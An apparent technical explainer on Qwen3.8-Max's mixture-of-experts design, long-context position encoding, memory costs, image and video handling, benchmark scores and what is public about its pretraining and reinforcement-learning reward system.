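The 95-billion figure doesn't account for the time chips spend reading parameters from memory, which is often longer than the time they spend calculating. A dense 95-billion-parameter model that processes 100 tokens together reads each parameter once and uses it 100 times. Under the same assumptions, Qwen3.8-Max would have to read about 2.1 trillion parameters, and the average routed expert would process only two tokens. This design suits a provider that processes thousands of tokens at once much better than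 a single user with one machine.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Unless developers add a mechanism to prevent it, a router usually ends up using only a small subset of the experts, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure mixtures of experts. At the start of training, some experts happen to score slightly higher, so the router chooses them more often. Training adjusts only the experts that run, so these improve and are chosen even more. In the worst case, every token would use the same ten experts in each layer, and Qwen3.8-Max would only ever use the same 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters.

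Uneven use also wastes hardware. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip has.

The usual remedy is a penalty called the load-balancing loss, which the training program adds to the prediction error:

L = N Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Suppose there are four experts and each token uses one. If the router spreads tokens and probability evenly, each f and p is 0.25 and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. If all tokens go to the first expert, with an average probability of 0.7, the penalty rises to 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training can't adjust f directly because f is based on a count and changes in jumps. Training adjusts p instead, and lowers p most for the busiest experts.

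The penalty competes with the model's main task of making good predictions, so its weight has to be small. The Qwen3.5 code sets the weight to 0.001 by default, so the collapse in this example would add only 0.0018 to the total error. The penalty has no effect if its weight is too small, but too large a weight makes the router spread tokens evenly even when that worsens predictions.

It also matters which tokens the program counts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, a paper mainly from the Qwen team, point out that most training software computed the penalty separately on each chip or small group of chips. Each chip or group processes only a few texts at a time, often all of one type. If a chip has only code, the penalty pushes the router to spread that code over all the experts, so none can specialise in it. The team instead added up the expert counts across the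 whole training batch before computing the penalty. Code can then go mainly to some experts and novels to others, as long as the total is balanced.

The researchers also tried this with a second method, which replaces the penalty with a correction to the scores. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how it works: each expert has an extra number that the router adds to its score when picking experts, and after each batch the training program lowers the number for busy experts and raises it for idle ones. The results for a model with 3.4 billion parameters were as follows:

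| Texts balanced together | Perplexity with the penalty | Perplexity with score correction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.17 | 8.52 |
| 512 | 8.04 | 8.08 |

Both methods did better with the wider count. To find out why, the team computed the penalty on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than what one chip would normally see. The perplexity was again 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of the texts, not the number of tokens.

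The gains also appeared in bigger models. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 5.78 to 5.60 and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 48.1 to 54.3, though the score on a test of Chinese knowledge didn't improve. The experts also specialised more clearly by subject, and the extra communication slowed training by less than 3%. The largest model Qiu and colleagues tested had 43 billion parameters, about a fifty-sixth the size of Qwen3.8-Max.

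Qwen hasn't said which method it used for Qwen3.8-Max, and Wallstreetcn notes that the team hasn't described how it trained a model this large. The public Qwen3.5 code includes the penalty, but it is off by default and meant for people training the model further, so the code is weak evidence of what Alibaba did internally. Balancing over the whole batch is a reasonable guess, since Qwen's own researchers found that it worked better and added little overhead.

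Even if the experts share the work evenly in training, they may not do so in use. If some experts specialise in code, a service for programmers will overload them. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) reports tests in which engineers spread the 512 routed experts over several chips when generating text and turned on a separate load balancer to even out the work.

### Many small experts or a few large ones?

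Each layer runs ten of its 512 experts per token, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. A model with 256 experts per layer, each twice as wide, and five running per token would have the same total and active parameter counts, but only about 9 billion combinations per layer. The main argument for small experts is that more combinations let the model tailor its processing more closely to each token, and each expert can specialise in something narrower.

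It is less clear how far to split the experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of how the design of the expert layer affects performance, found a best expert size with a fairly stable range around it, so splitting experts ever further doesn't keep helping. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) split each expert into two, four or eight narrower ones and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, sparsity and training data. The formula worked well for each expert size separately, but its coefficients varied too much between sizes for one set to fit them all. A rule for the best total model size or amount of training data may therefore not carry over from models with large experts to those with small ones.

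Small experts also add processing time. In Qwen3.8, ten experts each return a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token, so an 8,192-token prompt produces 1.25 gibibytes of expert outputs in a single layer. LMSYS engineers found that combining these outputs took up to 10% of the time needed to process the prompt, until they merged several steps into one. Kimi K3 has 896 experts, which are smaller still.

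*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the benefit of sparsity dropped sharply beyond 256 experts, half as many as Qwen3.8-Max has. That limit may not apply to experts as narrow as Qwen's, because the study came before DeepSeekMoE, the 2024 design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that showed the advantages of combining many narrow experts with shared ones.

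More worryingly, the same review reports that extra experts help a lot on tasks that depend on memorised facts, while gains on complex reasoning tend to level off. If this also holds at 2.4 trillion parameters, much of the model's size adds more to its knowledge than to its reasoning. That would be a poor match for a model meant for long coding and research tasks, though these tasks also require extensive knowledge of programming languages, software libraries and the research literature. No published experiment tests this on Qwen3.8-Max. Doing so would require training versions of the model with fewer experts.

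### Is the shared expert worth having?

A shared expert is meant to handle processing that is useful for nearly every token, such as basic grammar, which many routed experts would otherwise each have to learn separately. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyses a simplified case mathematically and finds that sharing helps when the shared network is better suited to the common pattern than the routed ones are, even if that pattern isn't simple.

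In most experiments, models did better with a shared expert, but the best size for it varied. *Towards Greater Leverage* kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the proportion that were shared from zero to 83%. Error was usually lowest when the proportion was small but not zero. The paper recommends a single shared expert, and Qwen3.8-Max has one among its 11 active experts, or 9%. Qwen's test models in *Demons in the Detail* had four shared experts alongside four routed ones, so the team has since moved a long way towards routed experts.

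*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) points to a larger share. The researchers trained small mixtures of experts to imitate one layer of a 70-million-parameter language model. The imitations failed to reproduce 3.0% of the layer's behaviour without a shared expert, 2.5% when a quarter of the network was shared and 2.3% when half was. But copying one layer of a tiny model is very different from training a large model on text, so this is weaker evidence about Qwen's design.

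The best share may not depend much on model size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that it stayed the same as models grew, although the choice of share had a more noticeable effect in larger models. This somewhat supports choosing the share in small experiments and keeping it for a model like Qwen3.8-Max.

The benefit of a shared expert also depends on the task. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), models trained on maths problems scored higher on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, when they had a shared expert. They scored about the same or slightly worse on two other tests, one of school science and one of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage.

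*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) suggests that shared experts can make it harder for the router to learn. In models with 498 million parameters, two of the 66 experts were shared, and removing one of those hurt predictions far more than removing a routed expert. The shared experts dominated each layer's output, so choosing different routed experts changed little. Training can improve the router's choices only if better and worse ones lead to noticeably different results. Qwen3.8-Max may be less prone to this problem because it has only one shared expert per layer and a gate that can reduce that expert's contribution for individual tokens.

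## How does it take in a million tokens, images and video?

Qwen3.8-Max has a native context window of 262,144 tokens, which Qwen's model card lists as extensible to 1,010,000. To go past the native limit, whoever runs the open checkpoint has to change how it encodes token positions. The hosted model accepts a million tokens by default, or roughly 750,000 English words.

The prompt, the reasoning and the answer share this window. APIYI's *Qwen3.8-Max Text Generation*, a guide from a company that resells access to the model, puts the longest prompt at about 983,000 tokens when reasoning is on. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-27b* gives a limit of 983,616 for a smaller model in the same generation. A prompt of that length leaves 16,384 tokens for the reasoning and answer. For agent work, Qwen advises allowing 393,216 tokens for reasoning and response, which limits the prompt to about 607,000.

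### Rotary position encoding

Without information about position, the score between a query and a key would be the same wherever the two tokens stood in the text. Qwen3.8-Max adds this information with rotary position encoding. The method treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, pictures each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, the pair (x, y) becomes

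(x cos mω − y sin mω, x sin mω + y cos mω)

where ω is the speed of rotation, in radians per token. When the layer then multiplies a query by a key, the result depends on how far apart the two tokens are and not on where they stand. Suppose that one pair is (1, 0) in both the query and the key, and ω is 1. Tokens at positions 12 and 10 contribute cos 2, or −0.42, to the score, and so do tokens at positions 1,012 and 1,010.

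In each head of the gated attention layers, every query and key has 256 numbers, and the model rotates only 64 of them, in 32 pairs, to encode position. The other 192 carry no position, so they can match content equally well at any distance. The Gated DeltaNet layers don't need rotary encoding because they process the tokens in order.

The 32 pairs rotate at very different speeds:

ωᵢ = 10,000,000^(−i/32), for i = 0 to 31

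The base of 10 million comes from Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with the same native window and the same 64 rotated numbers, so Qwen3.8-Max probably uses it too. With that base, the fastest pair of numbers makes a full turn about every six tokens, which helps the model tell neighbouring words apart, while the slowest would need 38 million tokens to make one turn.

### Stretching the window

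Ten of the 32 pairs rotate less than one full turn over the native window. The 23rd pair, for example, completes 64% of a turn. Over a million tokens, it would turn two and a half times and reach angles that rarely or never occurred in training, so attention could go badly wrong.

A simple remedy is to divide every position by four, so that token 1,000,000 gets the angles of token 250,000. But this also slows the fast pairs, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, the method that Qwen recommends for the 27B model, leaves the fast pairs alone, slows the slow ones by the full factor and partly slows those in between. It also sharpens the attention weights slightly. With its usual settings and a factor of four, YaRN leaves 15 pairs unchanged, slows seven partly and slows ten fully.

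| Pair | Tokens per full turn, native | Tokens per full turn, stretched by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 11th | 970 | 970 |
| 19th | 54,000 | 87,000 |
| 23rd | 408,000 | 1.6 million |
| 32nd | 38 million | 152 million |

After the change, the 23rd pair covers 62% of a turn in 1,010,000 tokens, which is back within the range it covered natively.

In the common open-source programs, the stretch applies to short texts too, because the factor stays the same whatever the length of the input. Two tokens 100,000 apart get the slow-pair angles that tokens 25,000 apart had before. Qwen warns that this may reduce performance on shorter texts, without saying by how much, and advises turning YaRN on only for long ones, with a factor of 2 if the typical length is 524,288 tokens. Qwen doesn't name an extension method in the Max model's card or explain there how the hosted model reaches a million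 tokens by default. Alibaba may have used YaRN, trained the model further on long texts, or both.

### The memory for a million tokens

For each token, the KV cache stores a key and a value of 256 numbers for each of the four key-value heads in the 23 gated attention layers:

23 layers × 2 × 4 heads × 256 = 47,104 numbers per token

At 16 bits per number, that is 94,208 bytes. The Gated DeltaNet layers add the same 145 million numbers however long the text is. A configuration file for the Qwen3.5 family on Hugging Face sets these to 32 bits each, which would take 0.6 GB.

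| Tokens | KV cache | KV cache if all 92 layers used gated attention | Gated DeltaNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.8 GB | 3.1 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 262,144 | 24.7 GB | 98.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 1,010,000 | 95.2 GB | 380.6 GB | 0.6 GB |

The hybrid design therefore cuts the cache to a quarter. Sharing keys and values among query heads saves even more. Without this sharing, the cache for 1,010,000 tokens would take 1.5 terabytes in the 23 layers alone.

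All users share the 4.9 terabytes of 16-bit weights, but each full-length conversation needs its own 95 GB cache, so about 51 such conversations take as much memory as the model itself. Long texts are also slow to process. For every new token, the chips have to read the whole cache again, and at a million tokens, comparing it with earlier tokens takes about eight times as much computation as all the active parameters.

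### Results on long texts

Qwen's model card reports two tests of long texts:

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 256K tokens, 8 needles | 92.9 | 86.7 | 93.8 | 83.2 |
| LongBench v2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

In MRCR, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject. The model must reproduce the answer to one of them, say the fourth, and is scored on how closely its text matches the original. This should be hard for a fixed-size memory, which tends to mix up entries with similar keys. A score of 92.9 suggests that 23 gated attention layers are enough for this kind of retrieval, at least at 256K tokens.

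LongBench v2 asks multiple-choice questions about documents, conversations, code and tables, with texts from about 8,000 to 2 million words. Most questions require reasoning about the text as well as finding the relevant passage. Guessing would score 25%. The test has 503 questions, so the 2.8-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max is about 14 questions. Chance could explain much of that gap, and even more of Qwen3.8-Max's one-point gain over Qwen3.7-Max.

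Neither result is much evidence of how the model performs at a million tokens. The MRCR test used 256K tokens, the same as the native window, so it didn't require stretching the window. Some LongBench texts are longer, but Qwen gives only an overall score and doesn't explain how it handled them. Qwen also ran several of its coding tests with a 256K window.

APIYI describes the million-token window as "verified", but its longest test used 128K tokens, about an eighth of the advertised length. In a much easier test than MRCR, the company hid markers in texts of 8K, 32K and 128K tokens, and the model recalled all of them.

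In the Olmo Hybrid study, the model's scores on long texts depended noticeably on how the researchers extended its context. The performance of Qwen3.8-Max near a million tokens may likewise depend as much on Alibaba's undisclosed extension method as on the architecture.

### From pixels to tokens

An image has to become vectors of the same kind as those for text tokens, and in the Qwen3.5 family this takes four steps:

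1. The software resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 32 pixels.
2. A vision encoder, a separate and much smaller network, cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each one into a vector. Its attention layers let every square draw on the rest of the image.
3. A component called the merger combines each block of four neighbouring squares into one vector, as long as the hidden vector of a text token.
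4. These vectors take the place of placeholder tokens in the prompt, between a marker for the start of the image and one for its end.

Each vector therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives the formula for Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7:

tokens = height × width / 1,024 + 2

A screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels is resized to 1,920 × 1,088, or 60 × 34 blocks, and takes up 2,042 tokens. The layers then process image and text vectors together, so a word in the question can use information from a patch of the image through the same attention that links it to other words.

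Turning a two-dimensional image into a sequence separates neighbouring blocks, though. In the screenshot, a block and the one directly below it are 60 tokens apart. The rotary encoding solves this by giving each visual token three positions, for time, height and width. The settings for both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-27B assign 11 of the 32 pairs to time, 11 to height and 10 to width. For text, all three positions are the same, so the encoding works as before.

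According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version gave each dimension its own block of speeds, which worsened results on long videos. The Qwen team now interleaves the pairs so that time, height and width each get both fast and slow ones.

Qwen3-VL, the previous line of vision models, fed visual information into the language model more than once, using a technique called DeepStack to take features from three depths of the vision encoder and add them at several layers. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing with Structured and Native Multimodal Qwen* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5 dropped DeepStack. The image now enters only once, through the merger, and the hybrid layers then process it.

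### What is public about this model's vision

The open checkpoint handles only text, so its files don't show how the vision part of Qwen3.8-Max is built. The best guide is the design of Qwen3.5, from the same family, whose configuration file lists a vision encoder with 27 layers, 16 attention heads and vectors of 1,152 numbers. An encoder of that size has roughly 0.4 billion parameters, which would be less than 0.02% of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba may have used a larger encoder for its largest model.

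Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists the hosted model's limits as 2,048 images of up to 16 million pixels each and 64 videos of up to two hours and 2 GB each. The pixel limit fits the family's formula, since 16,384 tokens of 1,024 pixels each make 16.8 million pixels.

The token window is often the tighter limit. About 60 images of the largest size would fill it, and for 2,048 images to fit, each would have to shrink to roughly 700 × 700 pixels. The Decoder reports Alibaba's claim that the model can process documents of more than 200 pages. This is plausible, because a scanned A4 page at 150 dots per inch takes about 2,150 tokens, so 200 pages need 430,000. That fits in the extended window but not in the native one, which holds about 120 such pages.

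### Early fusion

Many vision models start as finished language models. Developers attach a vision encoder, first train only the connection between the two, and later unfreeze the rest. Early fusion instead trains a model on text and images together from the start. Qwen says on GitHub that it trained Qwen3.5 this way on trillions of multimodal tokens, and that the model outperformed Qwen3-VL in reasoning, coding, agent work and visual understanding. Qwen3.8 builds on that architecture.

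The term also has a stricter meaning. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes early-fusion training as training every component from the first step, with no frozen stages. In the version it covers in most detail, images are converted into tokens from the same vocabulary as words, and the model learns to predict both with a single error measure. The mixture of text and images in each batch then directly determines what the model learns.

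Qwen3.5 probably doesn't fit this version, because it keeps a separate vision encoder, takes in images as vectors rather than vocabulary entries, and outputs only text. Qwen's phrase most likely means that the language model was trained on images throughout pretraining. That could still matter a good deal, because the parameters that process text would have developed with images from early on instead of adapting to them later.

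### Can it watch 100 hours of video?

For video, the software samples two frames per second by default and merges each pair into one set of tokens. Each token covers 32 × 32 pixels in both frames, so a second of video uses as many tokens as a single image of the same size. A pair of frames uses at least four tokens, enough to cover 64 × 64 pixels.

Alibaba advertises the model as able to take in 100-hour livestreams and turn them into searchable knowledge bases. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, so a prompt of 983,000 tokens has 2.7 tokens for each second:

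| Length of video | Tokens per second | Largest square picture, one pair of frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 273 | 530 × 530 pixels |
| 2 hours | 137 | 370 × 370 pixels |
| 10 hours | 27 | 170 × 170 pixels |
| 100 hours | 2.7 | Below the minimum of 64 × 64 |

At the default rate, 100 hours of video doesn't fit even at the lowest resolution. At 512 × 512 pixels, a pair of frames takes 256 tokens, so the model could process one pair for every 94 seconds of video. That might be enough to follow the broad course of a livestream, but it would miss most short events.

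The claim is compatible with the service's other limits, which allow 64 videos of two hours each, or 128 hours in total. A user could split a 100-hour recording into 50 files, but the files would still have to share the same context window.

The claim therefore depends on a memory outside the model. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), which reproduces Qwen's launch post in English, describes a "Graph memory" that records people, events, times and scenes and the connections between them. The tool for this is part of Qwen-MM-Plugins, a library Alibaba released with the model to add image, video and other functions to agent harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. According to the library's documentation (Qwen, 2026), the video-memory plugin builds a hierarchical memory of a long video once, and the agent then answers questions from that memory instead of watching the video again.

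Such a system can cover a recording of almost any length, because the model never has to hold all of it at once. But it can answer directly only from what is in the memory. If the memory doesn't include the colour of a passing car, the agent has to go back to the video and would need some clue about where to look.

Qwen's results show how much the memory contributes. On LVBench, a test of questions about videos that are often an hour or longer, the scores were:

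| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.8 | 84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.2 | 74.5 |

Opus 4.8 gained 17 points with the memory and almost caught up, so a model's own ability to understand video matters much less when it has the memory. Qwen3.7-Plus did slightly worse with the memory, perhaps because a model also has to use the tool well. Claude Fable 5 had the best score with the memory, 90.1, but Qwen lists no score for it without the memory.

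The test closest to the 100-hour claim is EgoLife, which uses recordings from camera glasses that people wore for a week. Qwen3.8-Max scored 80.3 with the memory system, between Opus 4.8 at 78.3 and Fable 5 at 82.3. This supports the claim only for the model and its tools together.

The models also have a gap in handling sound. Alibaba Cloud's guide for Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7 says those models don't process a video's audio track, and it lists only text, images and video as inputs for Qwen3.8-Max. Much of the content of a livestream or television series is speech, so the system would need subtitles or a transcript. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate Qwen line that does take audio. In September, the team added a second memory plugin that uses an Omni model to record who said what.

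The plugins can also give a text-only model some access to images. Morishige (2026) did this in *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash* by combining the plugins with a separate multimodal model. The same approach could work for Qwen's open checkpoint, but the main model would receive only the other model's descriptions of the images and would miss any detail they left out.

### Visual scores

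Qwen published a long table of visual results at launch, and Tabbit reproduces it in full. These are some of the main ones:

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 86.1 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (the same, partial credit) | 46.7 | 54.8 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| AndroidWorld (using a phone) | 85.3 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 77.6 |
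| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) | 82.3 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | 92.1 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos, with subtitles) | 90.4 | 85.4 | – | 89.5 |
| VideoMME v2 (with subtitles) | 68.3 | 49.0 | 52.2 | 71.1 |

The model is strongest at reading and perceiving. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, it scored 82.0 without tools, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.5 and Fable 5 scored 42.5. When the models could run code, for example to crop or measure parts of an image, they scored 91.3, 88.9 and 90.5 respectively. Better native vision seems to matter much less once a model has tools to examine the picture.

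In computer use, Qwen3.8-Max scores highest of the four models on OSWorld-Verified but lowest on OSWorld 2.0, where it fully completed only 19.4% of the tasks. Its high score on the older test is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would handle harder computer tasks.

### RecreationBench

Alibaba also built RecreationBench, which tests vision and coding together. A model gets a running application and has to recreate it from scratch, without the source code or internet access. It can examine the application only by clicking, typing and looking at what happens. The applications run on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web.

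The task requires the model to explore the original through its interface, write code, run its own version and compare the two. A screenshot can show that a button is in the wrong place, but the model has to press the button to find out what it does. Qwen describes the same loop in other visual work, such as a 3D interior in which the model notices that a television is upside down and corrects it.

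| Model | RecreationBench |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 |

Qwen doesn't explain in the notes to the results how it calculates the score, so 51.7 doesn't necessarily mean that the model recreated half of the applications. Qwen also designed the test and may have trained the model on similar tasks.

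Qwen3.8-27B has about a ninetieth of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Max but scored less than five points lower. It scored 17 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size. On this test, the newer training seems to have mattered far more than the increase to 2.4 trillion parameters.

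## What is public about its training?

Alibaba has outlined the reinforcement learning behind Qwen3.8-Max but has published almost nothing about the pretraining. Qwen's model card lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" and gives no token count, data mix, chips, optimizer or total compute. The card refers readers to the launch post for details, but the post doesn't include this information either.

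In August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted that the model had no technical report yet. It listed the training data, the methods and the knowledge cutoff (the date at which the data ends) as undisclosed. The Qwen team published a long report that month, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), but it covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller model with a revised design. The team does not seem to have published an equivalent report for Max since then.

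The optimizer, the rule that turns each measured error into changes to the parameters, is one of the more important gaps in what is public. According to the Flash-Next report, Qwen3.5 used AdamW, which sets the step for each parameter from that parameter's own recent history. Flash-Next mostly uses Muon, which calculates the change for a whole matrix at once. The team compared the two on a 25-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 structure, at twice the best learning rate. Training with AdamW produced 4.3 sudden jumps in error per 10,000 steps, compared with 0.2 with Muon. In a long training run, such a jump can force a team to go back to a saved copy of the model.

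Qwen3.8-Max has the Qwen3.5 structure, so AdamW is the simplest guess for its optimizer. But Qwen was already using Muon for Flash-Next by August, and may have used it for Max too.

### What the rest of the family suggests

Qwen3.5 is the best guide to the pretraining, although models with the same architecture can be trained on different data. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 launch post, *Qwen3.5*, describes early fusion on trillions of multimodal tokens. It also describes data with far more visual material than Qwen3's, more multilingual, scientific and reasoning text, and stricter filtering.

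The number of languages and dialects covered grew from 119 to 201. The vocabulary grew from about 150,000 entries to 250,000, so more words have their own token and the same text takes fewer tokens. Alibaba says this is 10–60% more efficient for most languages. Qwen3.8-Max's vocabulary is the same size, so it should benefit too.

Training on text, images and video together is often slower than training on text alone. The vision encoder is much smaller than the language model, and the number of images varies from batch to batch, so chips working on one part can have to wait for the other. For Qwen3.5, Alibaba split each part across its chips differently and overlapped the two parts' work. Alibaba reports that mixed training ran at nearly 100% of the speed of text-only training.

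The team also used 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation and kept 16-bit numbers for sensitive layers. This halved the memory needed for intermediate results and made training more than 10% faster. Alibaba says the method remained stable when scaled to "tens of trillions of tokens", which is the closest available figure to a token count for this architecture.

Alibaba Cloud says it trained Qwen3-Max, its top model of September 2025, with the load-balancing loss computed over the whole batch. Because that model has more than a trillion parameters, it is more likely that Qwen3.8-Max was trained the same way. Alibaba also trained Qwen3-Max with a context of a million tokens, using a method that processed long texts three times as fast as the usual way of splitting them across chips. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max may therefore get its million-token window partly from similar training, and not only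 from stretching the position encoding.

### A rough estimate of the compute

Researchers usually estimate pretraining compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes two operations per active parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. The Qwen team's own comparison is consistent with this. Flash-Next has about a third of the active parameters of the 397-billion-parameter model, was trained on about a third of the tokens, and took roughly a ninth of the compute.

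For Qwen3.8-Max, N is 95 billion and D is unknown. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3-Max, the result is

6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

The token count is an assumption and could be too high or too low. Flash-Next needed only a third of its predecessor's tokens, but a model with 2.4 trillion parameters could well justify more data than Qwen3-Max used.

| Training tokens (assumed) | Estimated operations |
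|---|---|
| 12 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 36 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

Until Alibaba publishes a token count, any outside estimate has to start from a similar guess.

The middle estimate would take 59 days on 10,000 chips that each completed 400 trillion useful operations per second. With ten of 512 routed experts running per token and the work spread evenly, each expert would train on only about 0.7 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens.

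The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the 23 gated attention layers. These would add about 2% for texts of 4,096 tokens and 13% for texts of 32,768, so they matter little unless much of the training used very long texts. It also leaves out the vision encoder, failed experiments and all reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could add a lot, since Alibaba says it scaled up the compute for it.

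### How attempts become a training signal

Qwen hasn't said which reinforcement learning algorithm it used for Max. A common approach is to have the model attempt each task several times and compare the results. The researchers behind *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters this way to work in a command line, with a reward of 1 if a checking program passed the attempt and 0 if it didn't. *Sampler Replay* (2026), which includes an experiment with a small Qwen model and the puzzle game Sokoban, uses a very simple form of the comparison:

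advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Useful tasks are therefore those the model can do only some of the time, and these change as the model improves. This is a major reason developers need a large and varied supply of environments.

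### Environments on three axes

An environment needs a task, files to work on, tools and a grader. Building each environment by hand takes a lot of work. According to Tabbit's translation of the launch post, Alibaba instead varied three parts independently.

| Part | How it varies | What the variation can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One task, several tasks, tasks of several days | Keeping to a plan and remembering earlier steps |
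| Workspace | Several files, nested folders, large mixed directories | Finding what matters and ignoring the rest |
| Harness | Different types, versions and installed skills | Working with unfamiliar tools |

In an invented example with 100 tasks, 8 workspaces and 5 harnesses, the team builds 113 parts, which can combine into 100 × 8 × 5 = 4,000 environments. A sixth harness would add 800 more.

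Not every combination makes sense. A task that asks for the termination clauses in a set of contracts, for example, needs a workspace with contracts in it. The combinations also overlap a great deal. The 4,000 environments in the example contain only 100 different tasks, and a model that has solved a task in Claude Code has less to learn from the same task in Codex.

Alibaba doesn't say whether it counts one task in two harnesses as one environment or two, so 4,000 environments could mean thousands of different tasks or far fewer.

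Varying the harness is meant to keep the model from learning habits that may fail in other harnesses. For example, one harness might let a model edit a file by naming the old text and its replacement, while another expects a list of changed lines. Qwen reports comparable results in five harnesses: QwenWork, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. But in its notes on DeepSWE, a coding test that it ran in two harnesses, Qwen says the model did better in Claude Code.

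### One reward system for very different work

Alibaba's reward system combines three ways of grading. A program that sorts a list is easy to grade by running it and checking the output, but a market report or a slide deck has no single correct answer.

Execution checks run the model's code and test what it does. In rubric grading, a judge scores the work against a list of criteria and can look at rendered output, such as a screenshot of a web page, as well as text. In agentic checks, an agent inspects the result, which may take several steps.

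Many tasks need more than one of these. If the task is to turn a spreadsheet of sales into an interactive web page, an execution check can confirm that the totals are right, but it can't detect overlapping chart labels. A judge with a screenshot can. Neither would reveal that the button for last year's figures does nothing, so an agent has to open the page and click it.

Alibaba puts all of this in one system for consistency. If each team writes its own grader, one may score from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. Two attempts that get 0 and 1 from the first grader have advantages of −0.5 and 0.5. On the second grader's scale, a failure and a full success would have advantages of −50 and 50, so that task would affect the parameter updates a hundred times as strongly.

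A grader that scores every attempt 0.3 too high does less harm than one that is generous only to some, because the group's average also rises by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same. If one grader gives credit for unfinished work while others give none, the model would learn to stop early in some environments and finish the job in others, without good reason. A common scale doesn't solve this, so the graders also have to apply similar standards. Alibaba says its system provides a consistent signal but hasn't published the rubrics, the judge models or the way it combines the three kinds of check.

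Grading of this kind also takes compute. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended medical questions and used a judge model eight times as large. The judge ran on four of the eight GPUs. The share of compute used for grading in Qwen3.8-Max's training is unknown, and it could be much lower because the model being trained is so large. But agentic checks take more steps than a single judgement, so the compute they need probably isn't trivial.

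### Why each batch needs balancing

The training program adjusts the model after each batch of attempts. If it fills batches at random, the mix of tasks varies by chance. If a type of task makes up 3% of the total, a batch of 64 contains about two of them on average, but 14% of batches contain none. One adjustment might then favour spreadsheet work and the next might favour coding, partly undoing the first.

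Alibaba's online data balancer rebuilds every batch so that tasks, difficulty levels, workspaces and harnesses are evenly represented. This is meant to make successive updates to the model more alike, which should keep training stable as compute grows.

Alibaba Cloud's post on Qwen3.5 describes an asynchronous system in which some chips run the model's attempts at tasks while others train it, so that training doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt. A quick bug fix may take minutes and a large project hours, so if the system trained on whatever finished first, the early batches would contain mostly short tasks.

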